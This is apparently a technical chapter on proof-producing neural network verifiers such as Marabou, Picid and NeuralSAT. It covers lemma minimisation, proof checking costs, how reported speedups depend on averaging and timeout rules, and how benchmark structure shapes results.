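Some lemmas contribute to a contradiction that would hold without them. At a leaf, the combined equation has a largest possible value, which is negative. Its distance from zero is the slack. Removing a lemma brings back the variable's looser original bound and raises the largest value by the lemma's contribution. For a variable with coefficient $c$, the contribution is

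$$|c|\,(u_{\text{input}} - u) \quad \text{or} \quad |c|\,(l - l_{\text{input}})$$

depending on whether the lemma supplied the upper or the lower bound. Here $u$ and $l$ are the bounds with the lemma, and $u_{\text{input}}$ and $l_{\text{input}}$ are the original ones.

In the running example, the largest value for the final contradiction is −0.25, so the slack is 0.25. Without the lemma $f_2 \le 0$, the best upper bound on $f_2$ is 0.5, because $f_2 = y$ and $y \le 0.5$. The lemma contributes 0.5, which is more than the slack, so the proof needs it.

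A lemma's own vector can also have slack. The lemma $f_2 \le 0$ needs only $b_2 \le 0$, but its vector proves $b_2 \le -2$, so the slack is 2, provided the lemma records only the bound it needs. The other lemma, $f_1 \ge 1$, improves the original bound $f_1 \ge 0$ by 1 and has coefficient −2, so it contributes exactly 2. The verifier can drop it because $f_1 \ge 0$ is enough to show $b_2 \le 0$. The proof then has one lemma and one final vector.

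When a vector uses several lemmas, the algorithm tries them in order of contribution, smallest first. Suppose a leaf has a slack of 1 and uses four lemmas:

| Lemma | Coefficient | Improvement in the bound | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The verifier can drop A, B and C, whose contributions add up to 0.9. The largest value rises from −1 to −0.1 and is still negative. Dropping D first would use up nearly all the slack, so the other three lemmas would have to stay. Isac and colleagues prove that dropping the lemmas with the smallest contributions first leaves the fewest lemmas for any single vector.

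At a leaf, the total has to stay strictly below the slack, because a largest value of exactly 0 is not a contradiction. The paper's printed algorithm also allows equality, which is correct for a lemma's vector but not for a leaf's. Dropping lemmas can also bring a contradiction's largest value closer to 0, for example from −1 to −0.1, which leaves less room for rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic. The paper does not report whether this made more proofs fail.

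Using the fewest lemmas for one vector does not always give the smallest proof. If D depends on 50 other lemmas that nothing else uses, dropping D removes 51 lemmas, while dropping A, B and C may remove only three. A global variant of the algorithm therefore tries to drop the lemmas with the most dependencies first. Neither variant tries to drop lemmas that another part of the proof already needs. If A, B and C have to stay anyway, using slack to drop them here would save nothing, so the verifier drops D.

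### Results on six benchmark suites

Isac and colleagues compared three versions with proof-producing Marabou without minimisation: tracing alone, tracing with the smallest-first rule, and tracing with the global rule. The table gives the changes from that baseline for the global version, averaged over queries that every version solved. CORA here is a set of robustness queries on a digit classifier, and MAXLEAKY is a wine classifier with several kinds of activation function.

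| Suite | Vectors per proof, before → after | Proof size | Solving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | −82% | +8% | −88% |
| CERSYVE | 163,592 → 51,493 | −69% | +20% | −80% |
| CORA | 49,202 → 11,550 | −77% | +10% | −78% |
| MAXLEAKY | 55,343 → 34,847 | −37% | −1% | −29% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | −69% | +7% | −66% |
| SAFENLP | 55,067 → 10,063 | −82% | +8% | −84% |

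Tracing accounts for most of the reduction. On ACAS Xu it leaves 59,231 vectors, and the global rule removes only about 6,000 more. The paper's conclusion describes the effect of tracing as an order-of-magnitude reduction, but the largest reduction in its table is about fivefold.

The overhead again depends on the baseline. The new versions use different data structures, which are slightly faster on most suites even without any analysis. Compared with a version that has these structures but no analysis, the global rule makes solving between 7% and 23% slower, and MAXLEAKY goes from a 1% saving to a 7% overhead. The table above is the right comparison for a user deciding whether to switch versions, while this one shows how much time the algorithm itself adds.

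The number of vectors is only a rough guide to checking time. A baseline CORA proof has a sixth as many vectors as an ACAS Xu proof but took 1,633 seconds to check, compared with 66 seconds, or about 150 times as long per vector. The CORA network has 1,750 ReLU neurons and roughly 570,000 weights, while an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so each CORA vector combines much larger equations. Checking time also depends on how many of a vector's entries are nonzero. The authors suspect that minimisation tends to keep vectors with few nonzero entries, which would explain why checking time can fall by more than proof size.

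For CORA, the solving and checking averages cover the same 104 UNSAT queries, so they can be added:

| Version | Solving | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,278 s | 1,633 s | 2,911 s |
| Tracing alone | 1,263 s | 456 s | 1,719 s |
| Smallest-first rule | 1,583 s | 266 s | 1,849 s |
| Global rule | 1,406 s | 365 s | 1,771 s |

Tracing alone takes the least total time. The other two rules produce smaller proofs, but finding the extra lemmas to drop takes longer than checking them would have.

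The savings in memory matter most for queries that had previously failed. These are the results for all 180 ACAS Xu queries:

| Version | SAT | UNSAT | Out of time | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41 | 82 | 0 | 57 |
| Tracing alone | 44 | 107 | 29 | 0 |
| Smallest-first rule | 44 | 104 | 21 | 11 |
| Global rule | 44 | 96 | 20 | 20 |

With tracing, none of the 57 memory failures remain. Half of those queries now get an answer, and the other half reach the time limit. Surprisingly, queries run out of memory more often with the two rules that produce smaller proofs than with tracing alone. The paper does not explain why. The extra analysis may need memory, or the order of deletions may raise peak memory use even though the final proof is smaller.

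The improvement was smaller on SAFENLP, where the smallest-first rule raised the number of UNSAT answers from 196 to 219, but 208 queries still ran out of memory. On MAXLEAKY, where proofs shrank the least, minimisation reduced the number of UNSAT answers from 163 to between 160 and 162. The verifier has to store where each bound came from, and on this suite the savings did not always make up for that.

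Abstraction could shrink proofs further by reducing the number of neurons before the search begins. Each vector would be shorter, and the search might need fewer splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* predicts much smaller proofs for this reason but reports no measurements. Proofs could also grow, because a less precise network has looser bounds, which can require more splits.

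### Proofs that shorten the search

The same tracing can also speed up the search, as Isac and colleagues suggested in 2022. It shows which splits a contradiction depends on, and the verifier can turn these splits into a clause that rules out that combination of phases throughout the search.

Suppose a leaf lies below ten splits, but the contradiction there depends on only two of them. A clause that excludes just those two phases together rules out a quarter of all combinations, many of them in parts of the tree that the search has not reached. A clause that excludes all ten phases together would be useless, because it rules out only one combination in 1,024, and the search would never return to that one anyway.

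Picid builds the clause from the leaf's Farkas vector. It ignores bounds from the query, and for each bound from a split, it adds the opposite phase to the clause. For bounds from lemmas, it first drops the lemmas that the slack makes unnecessary, then repeats the procedure on the rest. Dropping a lemma can also remove a split from the clause. If the clause shrinks from three phases to two, it rules out twice as many combinations.

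Logic solvers commonly learn clauses, and several earlier neural network verifiers do too. According to Isac and colleagues, those verifiers either learn the obvious clause or solve further linear programs to find a shorter one. Picid needs no further linear programs because it can tell from the multipliers which bounds matter. It also stores each lemma's clause, so later contradictions can reuse it. Each clause comes with its own minimised proof, and Picid writes a lemma's proof to the file only once tracing shows that a clause needs it.

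Picid solved UNSAT queries 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou with Alethe proofs, which more than makes up for the time spent writing them. The experiment did not isolate the effect of clause learning, because Picid also adds the SAT solver CaDiCaL and a new way of choosing splits, and either could account for part of the speedup.

### How long checking takes

In their 2022 paper, Isac and colleagues write that checking was shorter than solving "by a factor of 66.5%" on average, which is ambiguous. For a query that takes 100 seconds to solve, checking could take either 66.5 seconds or 33.5 seconds (66.5% less). The lower figure better fits the paper's introduction, which describes checking as usually considerably faster than solving. It also better fits the 2025 baseline results, in which checking averaged 66 seconds and solving 266, although the solving average includes SAT queries. Checking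 was faster than solving on either reading, but CORA shows that this does not hold for every network.

Checking proofs exactly in a standard format is slower than using Marabou's native checker. Carcara, the independent checker for Alethe proofs, took an average of 395 seconds on Marabou's ACAS Xu proofs, compared with 66 seconds for the native checker. Both averages cover 82 UNSAT queries, but not necessarily the same ones, so the sixfold difference is only a rough estimate. Part of the extra work is arithmetic without rounding. Alethe files are also long, because each step lists every equation and bound it uses. The example proof in the PICID paper is over 50 lines long for a network with two ReLU neurons.

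These are Carcara's average checking times, again for queries that every method solved:

| Benchmark | Marabou | Picid, one core | Picid, 16 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 395 s | 114 s | 288 s |
| CERSYVE | 103 s | 27.0 s | 27.3 s |
| SAFENLP | 61.8 s | 10.5 s | 14.7 s |
| MNIST_FC | 8.4 s | 2.9 s | 7.9 s |

Picid's single-core proofs take a third to a sixth as long to check as Marabou's. With 16 cores, Picid divides the query into subqueries for separate workers, each of which has its own SAT solver and writes its own part of the proof. In the running example, if two workers both discovered that the second neuron is inactive, each would write a proof of it, and Carcara would check both. Isac and colleagues suspect that such independent parts cause the longer checking times with 16 cores, and they plan to let workers share clauses and the proofs of those clauses.

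On ACAS Xu, the effect is large enough to cancel the benefit of parallel solving. For the shared UNSAT queries, solving and checking together took an average of 340 seconds with one core and 416 seconds with 16. The total still fell on the other three benchmarks. Carcara ran on a single thread, so checking the workers' parts in parallel might save some time.

The increase looks much larger over all queries. On MNIST_FC, the average checking time rose from 18 to 263 seconds, but the second average includes queries that Picid could solve only with 16 cores, and these are probably harder to check. On ACAS Xu, the parallel version gave 15 more UNSAT answers than the single-core version (110 against 95) but only four more valid proofs (98 against 94). Carcara ran out of time or memory on 11 of the parallel version's proofs.

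Activation pattern trees need less storage but more computation to check. An ACAS Xu tree with 13,000 leaves, each at a depth of 15 splits, would contain about 195,000 phases, while one full Farkas vector per leaf would take 7.8 million numbers, not counting lemmas. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* describes the overhead of recording such trees as minimal, but the checker has to solve an optimisation problem for each leaf it visits.

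The revised PICID paper tests this trade-off on ACAS Xu, the only benchmark for which Isac and colleagues managed to generate NeuralSAT proofs. On the shared UNSAT queries, NeuralSAT took an average of 49 seconds to solve each query, and its checker took another 731. Picid on one core averaged 226 seconds for solving and 114 for checking. Of NeuralSAT's 135 UNSAT answers, 58 had a valid proof, 22 had a proof that exceeded the checking limits, and 55 had no proof.

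The result was the opposite on image classifiers, where Duong and colleagues found their checker much faster on average than Marabou's. The difference may come from the queries. ACAS Xu properties cover wide input ranges, so many neurons can remain unstable at a leaf, and Gurobi then has to search through their phases again. Robustness queries allow only small changes to an image, which usually leaves fewer unstable neurons.

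## How a speedup is calculated and what it is compared with

A speedup is the time a task takes with the old tool divided by the time it takes with the new one. For query $i$,

$$s_i = \frac{t_i^{\text{old}}}{t_i^{\text{new}}}$$

If a query used to take 100 seconds and now takes 25, the speedup is 4. A value below 1 means the new tool is slower. Published speedups usually summarise a set of queries, so they also depend on how the authors average, how they treat queries that ran out of time, and which old tool they compared with.

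### Three averages of the same three queries

In this invented example, the new tool is much faster on one query, somewhat faster on another and slower on the third:

| Query | Old tool | New tool | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 s | 1 s | 32 |
| B | 40 s | 10 s | 4 |
| C | 300 s | 600 s | 0.5 |

Three common averages give very different results:

| Average | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
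| Ratio of means | $\sum t_i^{\text{old}} / \sum t_i^{\text{new}}$ | 372 / 611 = 0.61 |
| Mean of ratios | $(s_1 + \dots + s_n)/n$ | 36.5 / 3 = 12.2 |
| Geometric mean | $(s_1 \cdot s_2 \cdots s_n)^{1/n}$ | $\sqrt[3]{64} = 4$ |

All three calculations are correct. The ratio of means is useful to a user who has to run all three queries and wants to know the total time, which is 611 seconds with the new tool instead of 372. Long queries affect this ratio most, and here it depends almost entirely on query C.

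The mean of ratios gives every query the same weight, but a large speedup moves it more than an equally large slowdown. Suppose a new tool is twice as fast as an old one on one query and takes twice as long on another. The mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, so the new tool looks 25% faster. Calculating the old tool's speedup over the new one also gives a mean of 1.25, so the old tool looks 25% faster too.

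The geometric mean avoids this problem because a doubling and a halving cancel out. It is a reasonable measure of how much faster a typical query is. However, it gives a change from 0.3 to 0.6 seconds as much weight as one from 30 minutes to an hour, so a set with many trivial queries can hide changes in the hard ones.

Some papers count the queries that reach a certain speedup, such as 2x or 10x, instead of reporting an average. A single extreme query cannot distort this count, but the count doesn't show how many queries became slower.

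### Queries that run out of time

If the old tool reaches a time limit of 3,600 seconds and the new one finishes in 2 seconds, the speedup is known only to be at least 1,800. If both tools reach the limit, the speedup is unknown. Authors therefore need a rule for handling timeouts, and that rule can change the reported speedup as much as the choice of average can.

In the next example, the limit is 100 seconds and the new tool is faster on every query:

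| Query | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 s | 5 s |
| B | 30 s | 15 s |
| C | timeout | 20 s |
| D | timeout | 90 s |

Suppose that without a limit the old tool would need 2,000 seconds for C and 5,000 for D. The ratio of means then depends on the rule as follows:

| Rule | Mean, old | Mean, new | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tool's own solved queries | 20 s | 32.5 s | 0.62 |
| Only queries that both tools solved | 20 s | 10 s | 2.0 |
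| A timeout counts as 100 s | 60 s | 32.5 s | 1.8 |
| A timeout counts as 200 s | 110 s | 32.5 s | 3.4 |
| No time limit | 1,760 s | 32.5 s | 54 |

The new tool is faster on all four queries, but the first rule makes it look slower by penalising it for solving the hard ones.

The second rule is fairer, because both averages cover the same queries, and it is the most common rule in the work on proofs. But it drops every query that any tool failed to solve. If the new tool is better at hard queries, this usually hides its largest gains. It also hides queries that only the old tool could solve, which can make the new tool look better than it is. The result also depends on which other tools are in the comparison. If a third, weak tool solved only query A, the averages would cover only query A.

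If only the old tool timed out, counting each timeout as the time limit gives a lower bound on the ratio of means. SAT solver competitions use a penalised average called PAR-2, which counts each timeout as twice the limit. The penalty favours tools that solve more queries, but the factor of 2 is a convention. With a limit of 1,000 seconds and the same two timeouts, the PAR-2 ratio in the example would be 31 instead of 3.4. A PAR-2 ratio is therefore useful for ranking tools under one limit, but it does not measure how much faster a tool is.

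### Marabou 2.0 against an early version of itself

Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications. Each version had one core, 8 GB of memory and one hour per query. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries (57%) and at least ten times as fast on 263 (35%).

The paper's appendix lists the time for every query, so a reader can calculate the results for each application. The table below counts each timeout as one hour. Its totals match the published ones, so the authors evidently did the same.

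| Application | Queries | Speedup of at least 2 | Speedup of at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifier with haze in the image | 150 | 150 | 146 |
| Endless loops in robot navigation | 260 | 159 | 92 |
| Activation patterns in ACAS Xu networks | 235 | 38 | 25 |
| Explanations of digit classifications | 100 | 81 | 0 |
| Total | 745 | 428 | 263 |

More than half of the speedups of 10 or more come from the traffic-sign classifier, which accounts for only a fifth of the queries. The speedup ranges from 6 to 328 on that classifier, and from 1.2 to 3.9 on the explanation queries that both versions finished. Each of the 100 explanation queries is a series of calls to Marabou, so very fast and very slow calls probably average out.

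Marabou 2.0 was slower on 73 of the 260 robot navigation queries. On most of these, it still finished in under two seconds, and the difference may come from a slightly longer start-up. But one query took 43.0 seconds instead of 0.2, and another took 309 seconds instead of 24. Both were SAT, meaning that a violation exists. The search ends as soon as it finds one, so its length depends heavily on where the tool looks first. Marabou 2.0's default search procedure also makes random choices, and the appendix gives only one time per query, so a second run might give quite different times on SAT queries.

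The activation-pattern queries show how little an average over jointly solved queries can mean. Neither version solved about 80% of them. Marabou 2.0 solved about 40 and the early version solved 9, including 7 that Marabou 2.0 did not solve. Only two queries have a time for both:

| Query | Early version | Marabou 2.0 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,882.8 s | 2.8 s | 1,030 |
| Second | 160.5 s | 3,146.8 s | 0.05 |

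On these two queries, the ratio of means is 0.97, the geometric mean is 7.2 and the mean of ratios is 515. The number of solved queries is a much better measure of the improvement than any of these.

Unsolved queries also lower the headline figure of 57%. The 745 queries include those that neither version solved, which cannot show a speedup. Of the queries that at least one version solved, about 77% have a speedup of at least 2.

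Median peak memory fell from 604 MB in the early version to 57 MB in Marabou 2.0, a factor of about 10.6. This factor is a ratio of two medians, which come from different queries. The 604 MB is typical of the early version on traffic signs, while the 57 MB is typical of Marabou 2.0 on activation patterns. Memory use hardly changed on the explanations, so the tenfold saving does not apply to every query.

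#### What an old version can show

Comparing a tool with its earlier version is useful to people who already use it. The input formats and the machine stay the same, so the measured speedup is close to what they would gain by upgrading. Wu and colleagues identify the earlier version by its exact commit, so others can repeat the test.

However, the comparison cannot show which change caused the gain, because the newer version of Marabou has a new default search procedure, new bounding methods, a different way of handling case splits and a propagation pass that is 60 times faster. The size of the gain also depends on how slow the earlier version was, so a tool can become ten times faster than its first version and still be slower than its competitors.

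The choice of queries also limits the result. All four applications had already used Marabou, and both versions had to support them, so the test excludes networks that only the new version can read. Wu and colleagues also ran Marabou 2.0 on a single core without external solvers, so a user with Gurobi or many cores would see different times.

Wu and colleagues compare Marabou with other tools using results from the 2023 competition, where α,β-CROWN solved 721 queries, Marabou 594 and NeuralSAT 452. They acknowledge a clear gap between Marabou and GPU tools such as α,β-CROWN, especially on larger networks. The speedup over the early version does not reflect this gap.

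### Picid against proof-producing Marabou

Isac and colleagues compared Picid with a version of Marabou that they had adapted to write proofs in the same format, Alethe. They give average solving times over the queries that all methods solved, separately for SAT and UNSAT answers. The first version of their paper has these averages for UNSAT queries on one core:

| Benchmark | Marabou | Picid | Ratio of means |
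|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 646.6 s | 255.7 s | 2.5 |
| CERSYVE | 252.8 s | 90.4 s | 2.8 |
| SAFENLP | 115.5 s | 19.1 s | 6.1 |
| MNIST_FC | 336.1 s | 57.6 s | 5.8 |

The range of 2.3 to 5 mentioned earlier comes from the paper's 2026 revision, which also includes Marabou with its native proofs. The set of queries that every method solved may therefore have changed along with the running times.

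These ratios probably understate the gain. On ACAS Xu, Marabou gave 84 UNSAT answers and Picid gave 98, so the average leaves out at least 14 queries that Marabou failed to solve within 90 minutes and 32 GB of memory. On SAFENLP, Marabou gave 204 and Picid gave 249.

Picid did less well on SAT queries. It was 2.3 times as fast as Marabou on ACAS Xu and 4.2 times as fast on CERSYVE, but slower on SAFENLP and MNIST_FC, with speedups of 0.81 and 0.56. The SAFENLP slowdown matters little because the average rose only from 0.95 to 1.18 seconds. On MNIST_FC, the average rose from 586 to 1,037 seconds, and Picid found 30 violations where Marabou found 37. One possible reason is that Picid's learned clauses rule out regions without violations, which helps more when the search has to cover everything than when it can stop as soon as it finds a violation.

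A single average over both kinds of query would not show this difference. It would also depend on the mix of answers in the benchmark, which may differ from the mix in a user's own queries.

#### Sixteen cores against one

Isac and colleagues also tested Picid with 16 cores, while Marabou still ran on one. These are the speedups over Marabou for UNSAT queries, next to the part that comes from the extra cores:

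| Benchmark | Picid on 16 cores against Marabou on one | Picid on 16 cores against Picid on one |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| CERSYVE | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| SAFENLP | 12.9 | 2.1 |
| MNIST_FC | 6.5 | 1.1 |

The largest figure, 12.9, therefore combines a speedup of 6.1 from the new method with one of 2.1 from additional hardware, so only the 6.1 reflects how good the method is.

A speedup of 1.1 to 2.1 times is small for 16 cores, which could in principle make a tool 16 times as fast. On ACAS Xu, parallel Picid took 147 seconds and reserved 16 cores, or about 2,360 core-seconds, while Marabou needed 647 core-seconds. Parallel Picid would therefore cost a user who pays by the core-hour more than three times as much as Marabou on these queries. A user with one urgent query and an idle machine would still prefer parallel Picid.

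The comparison over shared queries again leaves out some of the benefit of using more cores. On MNIST_FC, Picid found 30 violations with one core and 63 with 16 cores. But its UNSAT answers fell from 212 to 200, and the paper does not explain the drop.

#### Why the fastest verifiers are missing

Isac and colleagues ask how fast a verifier can be if it has to justify every step in detail, and Marabou is a sensible baseline for that question. They considered using the version of Marabou from the work on the Imandra checker instead, but rejected it because it runs without optimisations. Picid would have looked better against that version. They also rejected cvc5 because it was far too slow.

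The first version of the paper has no running times for NeuralSAT or α,β-CROWN. Isac and colleagues argue that NeuralSAT's proofs, apart from their technical problems, are too coarse for the two tools to be directly comparable.

The difference in detail is a good reason not to rank the tools by time alone, but a weaker reason to leave the times out. A user deciding whether to ask for detailed proofs needs to know how much longer they take than the fastest tool without them. A speedup of 2.5 to 6.1 over Marabou does not give that comparison. The revised paper's times for ACAS Xu give part of it, since NeuralSAT solved the shared UNSAT queries about 4.6 times as fast as Picid on one core.

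### A solver for binarized networks

The largest speedups in work on checkable proofs are for binarized networks, in which every neuron outputs 0 or 1 and every weight is −1 or 1. These networks use only whole-number arithmetic, so rounding is not a problem and a SAT solver can in principle handle the whole query. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, report that their certified tools are 9 times as fast as earlier ones at deciding whether a violation exists and 218 times as fast at counting violations.

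The paper's method keeps each neuron as a single constraint. In its small example, a neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of three conditions hold: $x_1$ is 1, $x_2$ is 0, $x_3$ is 1. An ordinary SAT solver accepts only clauses, so using one requires first translating this neuron into clauses, usually with additional variables. For a network with a few hundred neurons, the translation can produce millions of variables and clauses.

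The new solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, instead keeps two counters for each neuron, one for the conditions that already hold and one for those still undecided. Once two conditions hold, the output must be 1. If the two counters add up to less than two, the output must be 0. The proof format has a matching step, which a formally verified checker, cake_xlrup-BNN, confirms.

#### Six baselines, six speedups

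The test set has 960 robustness queries, each about whether flipping a small number of input bits can change the network's output. The answer is UNSAT for 125 of them, and only these need a proof. The time limits were 500 seconds for deciding and 5,000 seconds for counting.

| Task | Baseline | Speedup | Baseline finished | New tool finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve and check | CaDiCaL with cake_lpr | 9 | 77 of 125 | 124 of 125 |
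| Solve and check | RoundingSat with VeriPB | 18 | 67 of 125 | 124 of 125 |
| Solve, with proof | CaDiCaL | 26 | 77 of 125 | 125 of 125 |
| Solve, with proof | RoundingSat | 3 | 123 of 125 | 125 of 125 |
| Solve, without proof | MiniSatCS | 2 | 960 of 960 | 960 of 960 |
| Count and check | ApproxMCCert with CertCheck | 218 | 41 of 960 | 827 of 960 |

CaDiCaL, the SAT solver that Picid also uses, works on the translation into clauses. RoundingSat accepts sums of 0-or-1 variables, which suit these neurons better. MiniSatCS handles the neurons directly, as the new solver does, but cannot produce proofs.

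Which baseline is stronger depends on whether the measured time includes proof checking. For solving alone, RoundingSat is the stronger baseline, with 123 queries solved and a speedup of only 3 against it. With checking included, it is the weaker one, because its checker VeriPB confirmed only 67 proofs in time. The paper's abstract gives a single speedup of 9 for both kinds of baseline, which is the more cautious choice.

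The comparison with MiniSatCS best isolates the quality of the new solver, since both tools treat neurons in a similar way and solved every query. The new solver is twice as fast as MiniSatCS. Avoiding the translation into clauses and checking faster therefore account for much of the larger speedups. Both benefit users who need proofs, but users who don't need them could already use MiniSatCS at half the speed.

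Yang and colleagues gave the baselines reasonable settings. They used an older build of VeriPB because the newer one was slightly slower on these queries, and they switched off a preprocessing tool for the counters because the tool performed poorly. They do not state whether they calculated their speedup factors by dividing mean times or by averaging the ratios for individual queries.

#### Where the factor of 218 comes from

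In the counting task, the tool estimates how many inputs near a given one change the network's output. It adds random constraints, each of which removes about half of these inputs, until a few are left. If $n$ inputs remain after $m$ constraints, the estimate is $n \cdot 2^m$. With the paper's settings, the estimate has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count.

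The certificate lists the remaining solutions, and the checker confirms that no others exist. Translating the problem into clauses adds variables, and each listed solution must give values for all of them too, which makes the certificates very large. The older counter, ApproxMCCert, finished counting on 663 of the 960 queries, but its checker could confirm only 41 results in time.

The factor of 218 covers only queries for which both methods produced a checked count, which is at most 41 of the 960 queries, or about 4%. The PAR-2 scores cover all 960. They are 19,256 for the old method and 3,068 for the new one, a ratio of 6.3. For counting without checking, the scores are 3,778 and 1,443, a ratio of 2.6.

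The small PAR-2 ratio does not mean that the factor of 218 is wrong. The old method's average score of 19,256 was so close to the apparent maximum of 20,000 that PAR-2 could not reflect how far behind it was. Even if the old method had finished nothing, the ratio would have been only 6.5. The paper gives the penalty for an unfinished counting query as 10,000 seconds, but an average of 19,256 is impossible with that penalty. The combined scores apparently use 20,000, which is twice the sum of the time limits for counting and checking.

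With a penalty of 20,000, the scores also imply that the old method averaged about 2,600 seconds on the 41 queries it finished, and the new method about 345 seconds on its 827. If the speedup of 218 is a ratio of mean times, the new method averaged only about 12 seconds on the shared queries, so these were among the easiest in the set. The old method did not finish the other 786 queries that the new method certified, so their times cannot be compared. The increase from 41 certified counts to 827 is the clearest measure of the improvement.

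None of these speedup factors applies to ReLU networks. The new solver depends on neurons that take only two values, so neither Marabou nor Picid could gain from its counters.

### What a report of a speedup has to state

Each omission in the three cases above leaves a reader unable to answer a practical question. A speedup needs at least the following information:

- **The task.** The clock may cover solving alone, solving with a proof, or solving and checking. For binarized networks, this choice reversed the order of two baselines.
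- **The baseline.** The report should name the tool, version and settings, and say whether a faster tool exists for users who can do without the proof.
- **The hardware for each tool.** If one tool has 16 cores and the other has one, the report should also give the result with equal hardware.
- **The queries in the average.** This includes how many queries each tool solved and how many they have in common, with SAT and UNSAT separate. Isac and colleagues give the first number but not the second.
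- **The average and the rule for timeouts.** A factor without these could be any of several numbers, as the two activation-pattern queries show.
- **The time for each query.** With these times, readers can calculate whichever average suits them and see which queries became slower. Of the three papers, only the one on Marabou 2.0 prints them.

A complete statement of a speedup can fit in one sentence, such as this one for Picid: "On the ACAS Xu queries that all methods found UNSAT (at most 84 of 180), Picid took 256 seconds on average and Marabou with Alethe proofs took 647 seconds, each on one core and without proof checking." This explains the ratio of 2.5 and lets readers see what it leaves out.

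## How benchmarks and problem structure change the result

Verifiers often rank differently on different benchmarks because each method handles some features of a query well and others badly.

### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

A verifier can divide the input range instead of the neurons' phases. On a small enough box, nearly every neuron is stable and bound propagation is almost exact, even in a very large network. But cutting the range of each of $d$ inputs into $k$ pieces gives $k^d$ boxes. Two inputs with 100 pieces each give 10,000 boxes, which are easy to check. Halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in a digit image gives $2^{784}$ boxes, or about $10^{236}$.

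The networks in the TLL Verify Bench benchmark have two inputs and up to 67 million parameters. In Kaulen and colleagues' 2025 results, PyRAT, which can split inputs, solved all 32 queries. nnenum, which follows sets of values through the layers and divides them at the ReLUs, found all 17 violations but proved only 1 of the 15 properties that hold.

The results were very different on SAT ReLU, the benchmark of logic puzzles with up to 100 inputs. PyRAT proved 9 of the 50 UNSAT queries, while NeuralSAT, which searches over phases, proved all 50. These tools differ in many other ways, so the counts are consistent with the explanation but don't rule out others.

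### Unstable neurons

The number of unstable neurons limits how large a search over phases can become. The ReluSplitter benchmark increases this number without changing what the network computes. The running example shows how this is possible. Its first neuron has an input $b_1$ between 1 and 4, so it is always active and outputs $b_1$. The network could compute the same value as

$$2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(b_1 - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - b_1)$$

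This equals $b_1$ everywhere, but both new neurons are unstable.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220 ReluSplitter queries, PyRAT solved 77 and nnenum solved 24. On ACAS Xu, one of the sources of these queries, each tool had solved at least 185 of 186. The other sources include image classifiers, so the unstable neurons that ReluSplitter adds explain only part of the drop.

The share of unstable neurons can also be a poor guide. Troxell and colleagues found that it hardly affected the rate of timeouts when the result depended on only a few inputs. They measured this dependence with the gradient $g$ of the margin, which is the correct class's lead over its closest rival:

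$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(|g_1| + \dots + |g_d|)^2}{g_1^2 + \dots + g_d^2}$$

A gradient of (3, 0, 0) gives a value of 1, and (1, 1, 1) gives 3. When the value is small, a few splits on the right inputs may resolve the query.

### Depth and activation functions

Each layer's bounds depend on the previous layer's, so errors can build up. If every layer doubles the width of the bounds, they are 1,024 times as wide after ten layers, but if every layer multiplies the width by 0.8, only about 11% of it remains. Depth alone therefore doesn't necessarily make a query hard. Troxell and colleagues built 50 queries on deep networks whose layers shrink every change in the input, and all five verifiers they tested solved all 50.

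The activation function also affects the result. Unlike a ReLU, a curved function such as the sigmoid stays curved after a split, so each split only reduces the approximation error. Some tools also don't support certain functions. On 22 queries about networks whose activation functions are powers, α,β-CROWN solved 16, NeuralSAT 11 and PyRAT none, while Marabou and nnenum returned errors.

Troxell and colleagues attribute the timeouts on these networks partly to higher powers. In a separate test with only even powers, α,β-CROWN solved five out of five queries up to the 16th power but only two out of five at the 22nd. Odd powers appear to be harder still. Among the 22 queries, all four with the powers 17, 19 or 21 timed out on every tool, while α,β-CROWN solved all 12 with even powers at the same distance from the decision boundary. This is probably because even powers curve in only one direction,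 which makes them easier to enclose between straight lines.

### Violations and narrow margins

One violating input is enough to answer a query SAT, and a simple search along the gradient often finds one. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant in the 2026 competition, found 85% as many violations as the winner (1,007 against 1,182) but gave only 27% as many UNSAT answers. Benchmarks with many violations therefore differentiate little between tools. On CORA's image benchmark, where most of the solved queries were SAT, SuperSimple solved 147 queries and the winner solved 152.

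On the image benchmark CIFAR100, SuperSimple found all 33 violations that the winner found but proved no properties, while the winner proved 127. This is largely because the α,β-CROWN team, which built the benchmark, removed every query that plain CROWN bounds could verify, and SuperSimple relies on CROWN and α-CROWN bounds.

UNSAT queries are harder to prove when they are close to the decision boundary. Suppose the smallest true margin is $m$, but the verifier's lower bound is too low by $e$. The bound proves the property only if $e < m$. If each level of splits halves the error, the search needs about $\log_2(e/m)$ levels, and a full tree of that depth has about $e/m$ leaves. For the same $e$, a margin ten times smaller requires about ten times as many leaves.

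Troxell and colleagues varied this distance on networks that use the tenth power. They placed the edge of the input range a chosen distance from a known point on the boundary and gave α,β-CROWN 300 seconds per query:

| Distance | Solved | Mean time when solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 of 5 | 7.9 s |
| 0.001 | 4 of 5 | 6.6 s |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 7.9 s |

The solved queries did not take longer as the distance shrank. The tool either answered within seconds or ran out of time.

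### The rules of VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP runs all tools on the same files, with networks in the ONNX format and properties in VNN-LIB. Each team chooses one of three cloud machines of equal cost:

- 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU
- 32 cores and a GPU with 24 GB of memory
- 8 cores and a GPU with 16 GB of memory

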